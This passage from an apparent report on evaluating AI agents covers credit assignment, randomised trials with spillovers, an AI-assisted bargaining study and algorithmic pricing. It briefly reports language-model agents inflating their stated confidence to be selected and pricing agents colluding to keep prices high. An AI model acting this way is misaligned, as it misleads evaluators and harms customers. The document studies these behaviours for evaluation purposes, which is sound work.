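The guarantees assume that every agent fully knows the environment. Ng and colleagues show that when agents reason differently, a resource can go to the one that values it less. In their example, two agents value a treasure at 100 and 90, and only one can enter the tunnel that leads to it. If the first agent subtracts the 90 it would have to pay, it reports a value of 10. If the second ignores payments, it reports 90 and wins. They also survey learning methods that could approximate the right values from experience, but the guarantees don't automatically hold for such approximations.

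Pivot charges also depend on honest reports. Zhou and colleagues found that language-model agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.22, on a 0-to-1 scale, when higher confidence could get their work selected. They then gave the agents a tool for calculating their payoffs. With a reward for accuracy alone, 75 percent of the eligible agents exaggerated enough to cross the selection threshold. Cancelling the benefit of being selected cut this to 2.1 percent, and adding audited outcomes and a pivot charge cut it to 0.8 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came without the pivot charge. If the evaluator can observe outcomes directly, calculating externalities from them is safer than using the agents' reports.

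### The cost of computing each measure

An evaluator can compute every agent's difference reward and externality from n + 1 evaluations, one with all n agents present and one with each agent removed in turn. Exact Shapley values require evaluating every possible group of agents.

| Measure for all agents | Evaluations | 3 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward and externality | n + 1 | 4 | 11 | 21 |
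| Pivot charge | n + 1 optimisations | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| Shapley value | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

Pivot charges take more computation than the table suggests, because each optimisation has to search for the best joint action. Moghaddasi's eight agents have 20 actions each, which makes 25.6 billion joint actions per step. Deshmukh and colleagues note the same growth for critics that cover every joint action. LOPT avoids the search but requires training a planner along with the agents.

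For larger groups, evaluators can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders, as *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes for teams of AI agents. With 20 agents, 200 random orders take at most 4,000 evaluations. The same paper subtracts each agent's running cost before dividing the credit, so an agent that does good work but is expensive to run doesn't receive full credit.

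In a random environment, a single evaluation requires many replays. Moghaddasi found that even 256 replays of each action were too few to rank one agent's 20 actions reliably. If the other agents have to retrain after each removal, every evaluation requires a new set of training runs. With ten agents and ten runs per evaluation, difference rewards take 110 runs and exact Shapley values take 10,230.

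Far fewer groups need to be evaluated when many agents are interchangeable. If a system has ten copies of one policy and ten of another, and their starting places are equivalent, only the number of each kind in a group matters. That leaves 120 groups to evaluate instead of more than a million.

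## Running trials in which participants affect one another

Nobody can rerun the same day of a live system without the new behaviour, as they could in a simulator, so the evaluator has to get that comparison from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the new behaviour. The usual analysis assumes that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. That assumption is likely to be false if some participants may gain by making others worse off.

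### What an ordinary trial measures

Suppose 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs, and a lottery gives half of them an AI assistant that improves their applications. Employers hire 300 of the assisted people and 200 of the others. An ordinary trial would measure a gain of 20 percentage points, the difference between hiring rates of 60 and 40 percent. But the assistant doesn't change the total number of people hired, because employers fill 500 jobs however many applicants have it.

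| Who has the assistant | Hired with it | Hired without it | Hired overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Everybody | 50% | – | 50% |

These rows are points on an adoption curve, and an ordinary trial measures only the middle point. To separate the effects, let Y(1, s) be the average outcome of treated people when a share s of all participants is treated, and Y(0, s) the average outcome of untreated people at the same share.

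| Effect | Formula | Job market, s = one half |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Y(1, s) − Y(0, s) | +20 points |
| Spillover on the untreated | Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0) | −10 points |
| Spillover on the treated when everyone else joins | Y(1, 1) − Y(1, s) | −10 points |
| Global treatment effect | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 0 points |

The first three effects always add up to the fourth. An ordinary trial estimates the direct effect, which here overstates even the local gain. Assisted people's chance of a job rose from 50 percent to 60 percent, a gain of 10 points. The other 10 points of the direct effect are what the comparison group lost.

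Large trials have the same limitation. One in France randomly assigned 43,977 job seekers to different kinds of counselling within each of 216 public employment offices. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments with few units* (2024) reanalyses the trial and notes that people in the same local labour market may have taken jobs from one another. The paper therefore calls its estimates partial-equilibrium effects, meaning that they leave out such displacement. A bigger sample would make these estimates more precise but would not bring them closer to the global treatment effect.

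A positive global treatment effect doesn't necessarily mean a global improvement, because it covers only the outcomes that the trial records. In the opening example, a trial that enrolled only the three sellers would show that the colluding agent had a positive effect on profit, but it wouldn't record the customers' loss.

### Randomising whole groups

The most direct way to estimate the global treatment effect is to treat everyone in some groups and no one in others. If job seekers in one town never apply for jobs in another, a fully treated town shows what happens when everybody has the assistant. In the example, treated and untreated towns would both have a hiring rate of 50 percent. This design can't separate the direct effect from the spillover, because a treated town contains no untreated people.

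Such a trial also needs many groups, for the same reason that a simulation needs many training runs. Suppose ten towns of 100 people take part, and outcomes within a town have a correlation of 0.05. The 1,000 people then give only as much information as about 168 independent people (1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05)).

Users of online platforms rarely fall into separate groups the way residents of towns do. At LinkedIn, a new way of ranking posts may change how much attention their creators receive. Engineers there form a cluster around each creator from the viewers who interact with that creator most, then give different clusters different rankings. They change the ranking only for viewers but measure the effect on creators, who are outside the treatment. The weakness of this design is that viewers follow several creators, so some of a creator's interactions can come from viewers assigned to the opposite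 version. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, measure this leakage as the share of a creator's interactions that come from such viewers. It was 20 to 30 percent in an earlier version of the method.

If the effect on creators is proportional to the share of their audience that sees the new ranking, a leak of 30 percent gives treated creators 70 percent of the full effect and untreated creators 30 percent. The trial measures the difference between the two groups, so it shows only 40 percent of the true effect. With a leak of 10 percent, it would show 80 percent.

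Su and Yan first tried dropping every creator with a leak above 20 percent. This removed 85 percent of the 2.2 million creators, yet the overall leak fell only from 30.0 to 28.7 percent, because the dropped creators' viewers still interacted with the remaining ones. Their new method first removes the creators with the largest audiences, typically the top 0.1 percent. It then drops the creators with the worst leaks a few at a time and reassigns the viewers after each step, which brings the overall leak below 10 percent. Su and Yan reweight the results to represent creators in general, but reweighting can't reveal an effect that only the largest creators would experience.

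Learned policies can also leak between groups if one model is trained on data from all of them. The model may pick up a behaviour in treated towns and use it in untreated ones, even though people from the two sets of towns never meet. Each arm of the trial therefore needs its own copy of the model, trained only on that arm's data.

### Varying the treated share between groups

A two-level design separates the direct effect from the spillover. Researchers first randomly assign each group a share of people to treat, then randomly choose whom to treat within each group. They can then estimate the spillover by comparing untreated people in partly treated groups with people in groups where nobody is treated.

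Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study job counselling in France. They assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered counselling (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), then drew lots to choose them. J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, reports in its summary, *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, that the trial had nearly 30,000 participants and ran from 2007 to 2010.

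According to J-PAL, people who had been offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have found long-term work after eight months than people in the same areas who had not been offered it. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported that difference as the benefit of counselling. The next table shows two situations that would produce the same difference. In the first, counselling only changes who gets a fixed number of jobs. In the second, everyone who gains finds a job that would otherwise have stayed vacant. The figures are changes in percentage points, assuming that eligible job seekers compete only with one another.

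| Share counselled | Fixed jobs: counselled | Fixed jobs: others | Extra jobs: counselled | Extra jobs: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.875 | −0.625 | +2.5 | 0 |
| 50% | +1.25 | −1.25 | +2.5 | 0 |
| 75% | +0.625 | −1.875 | +2.5 | 0 |

The difference between counselled and uncounselled people is 2.5 points in every row of both cases. Comparing areas where different shares of people were counselled distinguishes the two cases, because uncounselled people do worse as the share rises only if the number of jobs is fixed. Including areas where nobody was counselled in the comparison also shows how much uncounselled people lost in total.

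Crépon and colleagues found that the gains came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who weren't counselled. Displacement was strongest in weak labour markets and where the participants competed mainly with other educated workers. The gains had also disappeared after twelve months. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme had very little net benefit.

This is strong evidence that a randomised trial can find a real local gain where the global gain is close to zero, but the size of the displacement depends on the time and place. The same programme might displace fewer people in a boom, and displacement may be greatest in the first months, before employers have had time to create new vacancies. The comparison between eligible job seekers would also miss losses to people who weren't eligible, such as older workers who wanted the same jobs.

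The design assumes that groups don't affect one another, and it fails if people look for work across the boundaries. It also spreads the groups over several shares, which leaves few at each. One remedy for the small numbers is a test that makes no assumption about how outcomes are distributed. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) applies such tests to a cash-transfer trial in Zomba, Malawi, with 665 schoolgirls in 42 areas where the share offered money was 0, 33, 66 or 100 percent. The test compares girls who received no offer in areas with higher and lower shares, so it leaves out the 100 percent areas. It then reshuffles the shares among comparable areas many times and counts how often this produces a difference as large as the real one. A low count is evidence that offers to others affected at least one girl, but it doesn't give the average effect.

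### Randomising both sides of a market

When a market can't be divided into separate groups, the evaluator can randomise buyers and sellers at the same time. Liu, Shaikh and Toulis (2026), in *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments*, give the example of free shipping that applies only when both the buyer and the seller are in the treatment group. Suppose half of each side is treated and the average number of purchases per pair is:

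| | Treated seller | Untreated seller |
|---|---|---|
| Treated buyer | 9 | 4 |
| Untreated buyer | 6 | 6 |

Free shipping seems to add 3 purchases, since treated pairs make 9 and fully untreated pairs make 6. But treated buyers buy less from untreated sellers, 4 instead of 6, which is a spillover. Across all sellers, a treated buyer averages 6.5 purchases, only 0.5 more than an untreated buyer. Most of the apparent gain is therefore purchases that treated sellers took from untreated ones. That part of the gain would disappear if every seller offered free shipping, because there would be no untreated sellers to take purchases from.

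The bottom right cell accurately represents the untreated market only under local interference, the assumption that what happens between a buyer and a seller depends on their own treatment and on the shares of that buyer's sellers and that seller's buyers who are treated. Competition for scarce goods breaks this assumption. When treated buyers buy up treated sellers' stock, untreated buyers may turn to untreated sellers, which raises purchases in that cell. Liu, Shaikh and Toulis also show that a commonly used standard error can be too small for the average effect in the whole market, because it ignores part of the variation from randomising two sides, and they derive a larger one.

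If a trial can randomise only one side of a market, the better side to choose depends on how scarce the goods are. When goods are plentiful, buyers don't compete with one another, so randomising buyers works well. When goods are scarce, randomising sellers works better. In the job market, where jobs are scarce, the trial could randomly choose which employers accept applications written with the assistant. Each employer would fill its vacancies either way, so the trial would correctly show no effect on the number of people hired.

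Most markets lie between these extremes. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (Chawla and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies them with a model of a lodging site, where a booked listing is unavailable until the guest leaves. The standard estimator for two-sided trials is the average booking rate of fully treated pairs minus the average for all other pairs. Chawla and Syrgkanis prove that it overestimates the global treatment effect when that effect is small.

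In the model, the standard estimate of the effect of making listings slightly more attractive can be about two-thirds too high. This happens when half of each side is treated, the number of customers who arrive during an average stay equals the number of listings, and leaving without a booking is as attractive as all the listings combined.

The Double Diagonal estimator compares pairs in which both sides are treated with pairs in which neither is, and uses the mixed pairs to correct for interference. Its bias is in the opposite direction, so it underestimates small effects. When half the listings are treated, it has the smaller error of the two if not booking is at most about 2.3 times as attractive as the platform's options. In simulations, it had the lowest bias across a wide range of more realistic markets.

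Because the two biases have opposite signs, an evaluator can report both estimates as a rough range for the true effect. The proof covers only small effects in one idealised market, and chance error widens the range. Chawla and Syrgkanis estimate the number of bookings, which can rise while hosts or guests become worse off.

### Switching a whole market on and off

A fourth design, often called a switchback trial, treats the entire market at some times and not at others, in random order. Everyone has the new behaviour during a treated period, so treated and untreated people never compete at the same time. The design suits a single city or platform that can't be split up.

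A trial that switches the treatment on and off over time assumes that one period doesn't affect the next. Suppose customers buy 100 items a day, and a shopping agent leads them to buy on treated days some of what they would have bought the day after. If treated and untreated days happen to alternate, sales might be 120 on treated days and 80 on untreated days. The trial would show a gain of 40 a day, although total sales haven't changed. As in the job market, the gain comes at the expense of the comparison group, which here consists of days instead of people.

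Slow responses cause a different error. In the model by Guo and colleagues, a shopping agent could help the average shopper at first but leave them worse off once sellers adjusted their prices. If sellers review their prices once a month, a trial that switches every day will miss most of this response. Learning agents make the problem worse, because a policy trained on treated days doesn't return to its old state when the treatment stops, and a language-model agent may keep notes from the day before.

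Evaluators can leave out the first part of each period, restore the agents' saved policies and memory at every switch, and make the periods longer. But longer periods make the estimate less precise, because eight weeks contain 56 daily periods and only eight weekly ones. Evaluators also can't restore people's memories and habits. If the market takes months to settle, they need separate markets that stay treated or untreated throughout.

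### Using what is known about the market

Sometimes the evaluator knows the rules that turn people's choices into outcomes and can use them to calculate the spillover. In the job market, suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the assistant adds 20 points, and employers hire the 500 applicants with the highest scores. If half of the applicants have the assistant, the cutoff for being hired is 60, which gives the hiring rates of 60 percent with the assistant and 40 percent without it. The cutoff would be 50 if nobody had the assistant and 70 if everybody did, and in both cases half of the applicants would get a job. An ordinary trial goes wrong because it treats the cutoff of 60 as fixed.

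*Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2026) turns this idea into an estimator for auctions and for systems that assign pupils to schools. The estimator uses data from one market to predict what everyone would submit with and without the treatment, then reruns the market's rules on each set of submissions to find the resulting cutoffs. This needs no separate towns, but it assumes that one person's treatment doesn't change what other people submit. That assumption is reasonable when the rules make honesty the best choice for everyone. It would fail for bidding agents that watch their rivals and learn from them.

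Munro applies the method to Chile, where some families received government information about school quality. When spillovers were ignored, the information seemed to raise low-income families' access to good schools by nearly 1.5 percentage points. Accounting for competition for places reduced the estimate to 0.5 points. Giving the information only to selected families would raise access by an estimated 1.8 points, so here treating fewer people does more for the group as a whole. Families reported whether they had received the information, so the estimates also depend on how well the analysis adjusts for differences between families. If the good schools were already full, any low-income child who gained a place displaced another child.

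Spillovers can also be local or global. *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* (Park and Yang, 2026) divides a policy's effect into a direct effect, a local spillover between people who are connected, and a global spillover through something everyone shares, such as prices. Suppose a new routing policy has a direct effect of +5 on delivery agents, the information they pass to nearby agents adds 2, and the congestion they cause across the city subtracts 4. The total effect is +3, but a study that measured only the direct effect and the local spillover would report +7.

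Researchers often model either local or global spillovers and ignore the other kind. Park and Yang show that in large samples, an estimator designed for local spillovers still recovers the local part when global spillovers exist, and the reverse also holds. Such an estimate is therefore usable as long as it isn't mistaken for the whole spillover. Measuring the global part requires additional variation, for example from randomly changing prices. The effects Park and Yang define are also for a small increase in the share of participants treated. Treating everyone may have a different effect, as it did with the shortcut on the Braess network.

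### A bargaining trial with voluntary AI help

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which people's use of AI could directly affect others. They used the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues, in which three players with private values propose trades to one another. The 243 participants formed 81 groups, and each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. An Advisor recommended a move, a Coach commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate made the move without asking. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Everyone in a group had access to the same kind of help and could decide at each turn whether to use it, but the other players couldn't see that choice.

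The main outcome was the group's share of the achievable surplus, which was 53.7 percent for groups without AI. The table shows the estimated effect of AI access in percentage points, with intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Access to | Effect on the group | 95% interval | p-value | p-value corrected for three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 | −7.2 to 8.4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
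| Coach | +2.6 | −5.2 to 10.4 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 0.6 to 16.2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Only the Delegate had a statistically significant effect on the group's surplus, and only before correcting for the testing of three kinds of help. The estimated gain is large, nearly a sixth of the surplus groups achieved without AI, but the data are also compatible with almost no gain. Because the surplus includes all three players, a real effect would be a global improvement within the game.

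Two features of the trial weaken the comparison. The groups without AI came from the earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. The rules and payments were the same, but the participants may have differed. Waiting for the model also took up an average of 18 percent of each one-minute turn, which left players less time to consider the Advisor's or Coach's suggestions. The Delegate acted directly, so part of its lead may come from the time limit.

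Going by the participants' preferences would have led to a different choice. When asked which kind of help they would use again, 44 percent chose the Advisor and 19 percent chose the Delegate.

### Whether the unassisted players really gained

In games with the Delegate, players who never used it to propose a trade earned 21.6 percent more than players in the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a benefit that the Delegate's better proposals brought to everyone. These players earned 21.8 percent of the group's achievable surplus, compared with 17.9 percent without AI. The difference of 3.9 percentage points has a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 7.8, so the relative gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 44 percent. The p-value is 0.054, or 0.16 after correction.

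A larger sample would narrow that interval but would not fix a more basic problem. The experiment randomly assigned which kind of help each group could use, but players chose whether to use it. Those who declined may have been better at the game to begin with. Suppose half of all players would earn 24 percent without AI and the other half 12, for an average of 18. If five out of six non-users came from the stronger half, non-users would average 22 percent even without any spillover.

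Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer evidence that selection explains at least part of the gain. Players accepted about as many AI-assisted trades in Advisor games (158) as in Delegate games (160), and the trades created similar value. If good proposals helped everyone, non-users should have gained in Advisor games too, but they earned 1.7 points less than players without AI (interval −6.0 to 2.6).

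That result also counts against the simplest version of the selection argument, because if strong players generally refused AI, non-users should have done well in Advisor games too. Selection could still explain the pattern if people who refuse to hand over control differ from those who refuse advice, and chance could also explain much of it. Players did not detectably earn more when their partners used the Delegate more often.

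The definition of a non-user adds some doubt. Non-users include players who let the Delegate accept or reject offers but never let it propose one. They also include players whose partners never used the Delegate to propose offers, and who therefore can't have benefited from a partner's AI proposals. About 35 percent of players in Delegate games were non-users, so if players had decided independently, about one non-user in eight would have had two partners who were also non-users.

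Voluntary use also complicates the estimate for users. Access to the Delegate raised the average player's result by 2.8 points, with an interval from about −0.1 to 5.7. Zhu and colleagues divide this by the 64.6 percent of players who used the Delegate for a proposal, which gives 4.3 points per user. This is correct only if access did nothing for non-users, which contradicts the claim that non-users gained. Users earned 20.1 percent of the achievable surplus, 2.2 points more than players without AI. That figure depends on who chose to use the Delegate, but the gap between 2.2 and 4.3 shows how much the adjustment relies on assigning the whole gain to users. Zhu and colleagues note that the 4.3 points combine the effects of a player's own use and partners' use.

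A two-level version of the trial could measure the spillover directly. The researchers would randomly give access to none, one, two or all three members of each group, then compare members without access in partly treated groups with members of groups where nobody had access. Players could still decline to use the Delegate, but declining would no longer affect which side of the comparison they were on. The trial would also need more people. At the precision of the current estimate, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true spillover of 3.9 points would take roughly twice as many on each side of the comparison.

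## Reading the evidence from deployed pricing and traffic systems

Most systems go into use without a randomised trial. Firms choose when to adopt a new behaviour, so adopters may differ from other firms in ways that would have raised their profits anyway. Even when adoption clearly caused a gain, the evaluator has to work out whether the gain came from serving customers better or from charging them more.

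### Two explanations for higher profit

If landlords earn more after they start using software that recommends rents, the software may be responding better to demand by detecting sooner than a person would that tenants are becoming scarce or plentiful. Or it may be reducing competition, so that landlords who use it stop undercutting one another. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) sets out what each explanation predicts.

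| What to compare | Better response, in a recession | Better response, in a boom | Softer competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters' rents against other landlords' | Lower | Higher | Higher or equal |
| Adopters' occupancy against other landlords' | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Adopters' rents as more neighbours adopt | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Adopters' occupancy as more neighbours adopt | Falls | Rises | Falls |

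In a recession, a landlord who is slow to react keeps the rent too high and ends up with empty apartments, while an alert one cuts the rent and fills them. Landlords who coordinate would not charge less than their neighbours, so lower rents among adopters of a pricing system during a recession can be evidence that they are responding better to the market. In a boom, better response and coordination both predict higher rents and more vacancies for adopters, so comparing them with other landlords then can't show which explanation is right.

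The last two rows show how to detect coordination. As more neighbours adopt the software, adopters' rents and occupancy move in the same direction if it only improves their response to demand, but in opposite directions if it coordinates their pricing. Under coordination, adopters can charge more and accept more vacancies because a tenant who leaves one adopter is increasingly likely to rent from another.

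Better response doesn't guarantee that renters gain. In the paper's model, raising rents faster in a boom increases the total, but renters pay more.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany makes petrol prices public, which gives researchers a detailed record and lets each station's software track rivals' prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses this record to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

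The researchers had no list of the stations that used algorithmic pricing, so they inferred adoption from behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they looked for a sharp change in four habits: how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to the price of crude oil, and how it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

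Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, an owner might buy the software just as a rival closes, which would raise the station's margin anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a decision at headquarters is less likely to reflect one station's circumstances. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent.

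A higher margin fits both explanations, so the argument depends on where margins rose.

| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40 percent higher than where none adopt |

Stations without local rivals did not gain from the software, and stations with a rival gained only when the rival also adopted it. Softer competition explains both results better than an improved response to demand. If the software had mainly improved that response, stations should have gained whether or not they had a rival, and whether or not the rival adopted. A pilot at one of two competing stations would have shown no effect on margins, although adoption by both raises them sharply.

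In markets where every station adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects an immediate match has little to gain from a cut. The programs need not have learned to collude for drivers to pay more. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) shows in a model that simple rules for reacting to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

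Drivers are the main outsiders, and the study measures only part of their loss. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, a 40 percent higher margin would cost drivers about 3 cents more per litre. But price records don't show how much less fuel drivers bought or whether they drove further to find cheaper fuel. If they bought almost as much as before, nearly all their loss is a transfer to the stations, and the total for drivers and stations together hardly changes.

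The conclusion would not hold if the inferred dates marked something other than new software, or if brands made another change at the same time, such as starting a loyalty scheme that raised margins. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to test the inferred dates and show whether rivals used the same product, which matters because a shared product could pass information between them.

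### Rental housing in the United States

Calder-Wang and Kim had a record of which software each company used and data on occupancy, both of which the German study lacked. They collected adoption dates from conference surveys, software makers' announcements and company websites, and matched them to 37,216 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. Nearly all of those used RealPage's YieldStar or LRO, a rival product that RealPage bought in December 2017.

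Buildings that adopted the pricing software cut rents in the recession. In 2009 they charged about 4 percent less than similar buildings without it, and in 2015 about 3 percent more. The 2009 discount is good evidence that adopters responded better to market conditions, since coordination alone wouldn't lower rents.

The evidence that the lower rents filled more apartments is weaker. By the researchers' preferred method, adopters' occupancy in 2009 was 0.4 percentage points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. An older method gives a smaller but statistically significant increase. A version that adjusts for which companies chose to adopt gives a decrease that is not statistically significant. Without extra tenants, a lower rent is mostly a transfer from landlords to renters, so the size of any global gain in the recession is uncertain.

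Calder-Wang and Kim also estimate that YieldStar's users charged about 4 percent more rent, and had occupancy 4 percentage points lower, in neighbourhoods where all apartments used the software than in neighbourhoods where almost none did. For LRO, the differences were about 7 percent and 6 points. Better response alone can't explain why rents rose while occupancy fell, but rising costs could. If wages or insurance premiums went up most in the neighbourhoods where the software spread, landlords there would have charged more and filled fewer apartments even without coordinating.

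### Testing for coordination when costs are unknown

Calder-Wang and Kim built a statistical model of ten cities. They estimated how many tenants each building would lose if it raised its rent, and where those tenants would go. From this they calculated two markups for every building: the most profitable one if each owner maximises only its own profit, and the most profitable one if all users of the same software maximise their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives what the building's cost must have been under that assumption.

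The right assumption about whether landlords compete or coordinate should imply believable costs. Suppose a new building that uses the same software opens next door. A competing landlord would cut its markup by $40, while a coordinating one would cut it by $10. If the rent falls by $10, an analyst who assumes competition must conclude that the old building's costs rose by $30 just as the new one opened. An analyst who assumes coordination needs no change in costs. One such coincidence would mean little, but the researchers looked for such coincidences across more than 11,000 buildings.

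For 2009 to 2017, joint profit maximisation fits better among users of the same software, with test statistics of 2.82 for RealPage and 2.21 for LRO. Values above 1.96 are statistically significant. (The paper's text gives 2.93 and 2.67, which lead to the same conclusion.) The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. After RealPage bought LRO, the statistic for full coordination among all its customers was 1.48, which is inconclusive, though the test still favoured partial coordination over none.

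The test shows which of two assumptions fits better, but both could be wrong. It also relies on the estimated demand and assumes that whatever shifts markups, such as the number of similar buildings nearby, doesn't also shift costs. If new buildings nearby also raise maintenance workers' wages, for example, the test could give the wrong answer.

### How much renters paid

The estimated difference between the two markups was $25 per apartment per month in 2019, or 1.4 percent of the average rent. Across 4.2 million apartments, that comes to $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion, which doesn't follow from its monthly figure.

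Slides Calder-Wang and Kim presented the same month give $53 instead of $25. The higher figure rests on the assumption that RealPage coordinates all users of both products. The test doesn't establish this, and RealPage says neither product had access to the other's data.

In December 2024, the US government published a still higher estimate of the cost, $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. This isn't independent confirmation, because the calculation uses an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates, which they have since revised (Council of Economic Advisers, *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2024). The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) states that the estimate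 covers only coordination, so it leaves out any benefit from better response.

The $25 estimate has the same limitation. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in Seattle in 2009, more responsive pricing lowered adopters' rents by more than coordination raised them, but that in 2019 both raised rents. An evaluator measuring the software's overall effect on renters has to include both, and the result depends on the year.

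The figure also covers only tenants in buildings that use the software. Other landlords may raise their rents when adopters do, so Calder-Wang and Kim consider the figure a lower bound on the cost of coordination. They don't estimate what those landlords' tenants lost.

You can't tell how total welfare changed from a higher rent alone, either. Suppose a building lets 95 of its 100 apartments at $1,800 a month. Coordination raises the rent by $25, and one more apartment stays empty. The remaining 94 tenants together pay the landlord $2,350 more a month. The landlord loses $1,800 in rent on the empty apartment but saves, say, $300 in upkeep, for a net gain of $850. Total welfare falls by $1,500, all because of the empty apartment. If the household that left rents an apartment elsewhere that would have stood empty, another landlord's gain offsets much of that loss.

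### Objections from software makers and economists

RealPage says that its software gives more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents, and that it uses pooled, anonymous data to estimate how strongly tenants react to price. Landlords may ignore its recommendations, although they reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of them. Calder-Wang and Kim would need to know whether the software estimates how many tenants one building would lose by raising rents or how many RealPage's customers would lose as a group, and the public description is consistent with either. The software would recommend a competitive rent in the first case and a higher one in the second.

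*The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, from the apartment industry association AAMD, argues that the software recommends lower rents when apartments sit empty, and that owners can never recover the rent they lose by overpricing an apartment. Both claims can be true even if the software coordinates rents, because a cartel also loses money on empty apartments and lowers its price when demand falls.

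Economists have raised stronger objections. Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that landlords have little to gain from coordinating when most buildings are nearly full. A full building can't take a rival's tenants, so it puts little pressure on the rival's rent even without coordination. Average occupancy in the United States was 94.3 percent in February 2026. They contrast a rent increase of about 1.5 percent with a rise of about 28 percent in margins at German petrol stations in two-station markets, but percentage changes in rent and margins aren't directly comparable. Two of the four authors have consulted on price-fixing cases of this kind.

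This argument explains why the effect might be small, but not why it would be zero. Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates suggest another reason it might be small. Of the households that leave a building in their data because of a higher rent, 79 percent move to rental housing outside the data, such as smaller buildings. Even if every large building coordinated, the group would keep only about a fifth of the tenants who left one of its buildings over rent.

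Doane and colleagues also argue that sharing data can lower rents. A landlord who knows a rival has empty apartments will cut prices to compete, and better forecasts give landlords less reason to hold apartments empty in the hope of a better tenant. If these effects dominated, rents should be lower and occupancy higher where more landlords use the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim found the opposite, though differences in costs might be hiding the effect.

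Calder-Wang and Kim, with two co-authors, raise the objection most likely to overturn their own conclusion. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, they point out that shared information can change rents even when every landlord competes. They develop a method for finding which rents competition could explain under any arrangement of shared information. If competition could explain the observed rents, the evidence for coordination would largely disappear. Renters would still have paid the higher rents, but the remedy might be different.

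Mistakes in the software could also look like coordination. A program that underestimates how many tenants will leave recommends rents that are too high, whatever its designers intended. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the programs, and they state in their slides that the results are not forensic evidence of collusion.

RealPage's settlement with the US Department of Justice may provide a better test. The company agreed to stop using competitors' private data in its live recommendations, and Doane and colleagues report that it may now use only data at least twelve months old. If sharing current data kept rents high, adopters' rents should now fall relative to other landlords', most of all in neighbourhoods where many landlords use the software, whereas they should rise if sharing the data sharpened competition. The settlement also removes features that limited price cuts, so a fall in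 rents wouldn't prove that the data were responsible.

### What laboratory sellers add

Laboratory work on pricing programs began with learners simpler than language models. In experiments cited by Clark and Ershov, including those by Calvano and colleagues (2020), reinforcement-learning programs gradually learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts for a limited time. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), some economists doubted that these results mattered in practice because such programs often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them. Fish and colleagues (2024) then drew attention to the same risk in language models, which don't need that training.

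In the newer results, whether language-model sellers keep prices high depends on the model and the number of sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also examines whether collusion survives differences between sellers, such as how much weight they give to future profit. Doane and colleagues cite it as evidence that coordination breaks down when firms differ modestly in patience, data or software. The rental study fits this, since it detected coordination only among users of the same product. But using different models doesn't guarantee competition, since prices in Lee's mixed markets were also above the competitive level.

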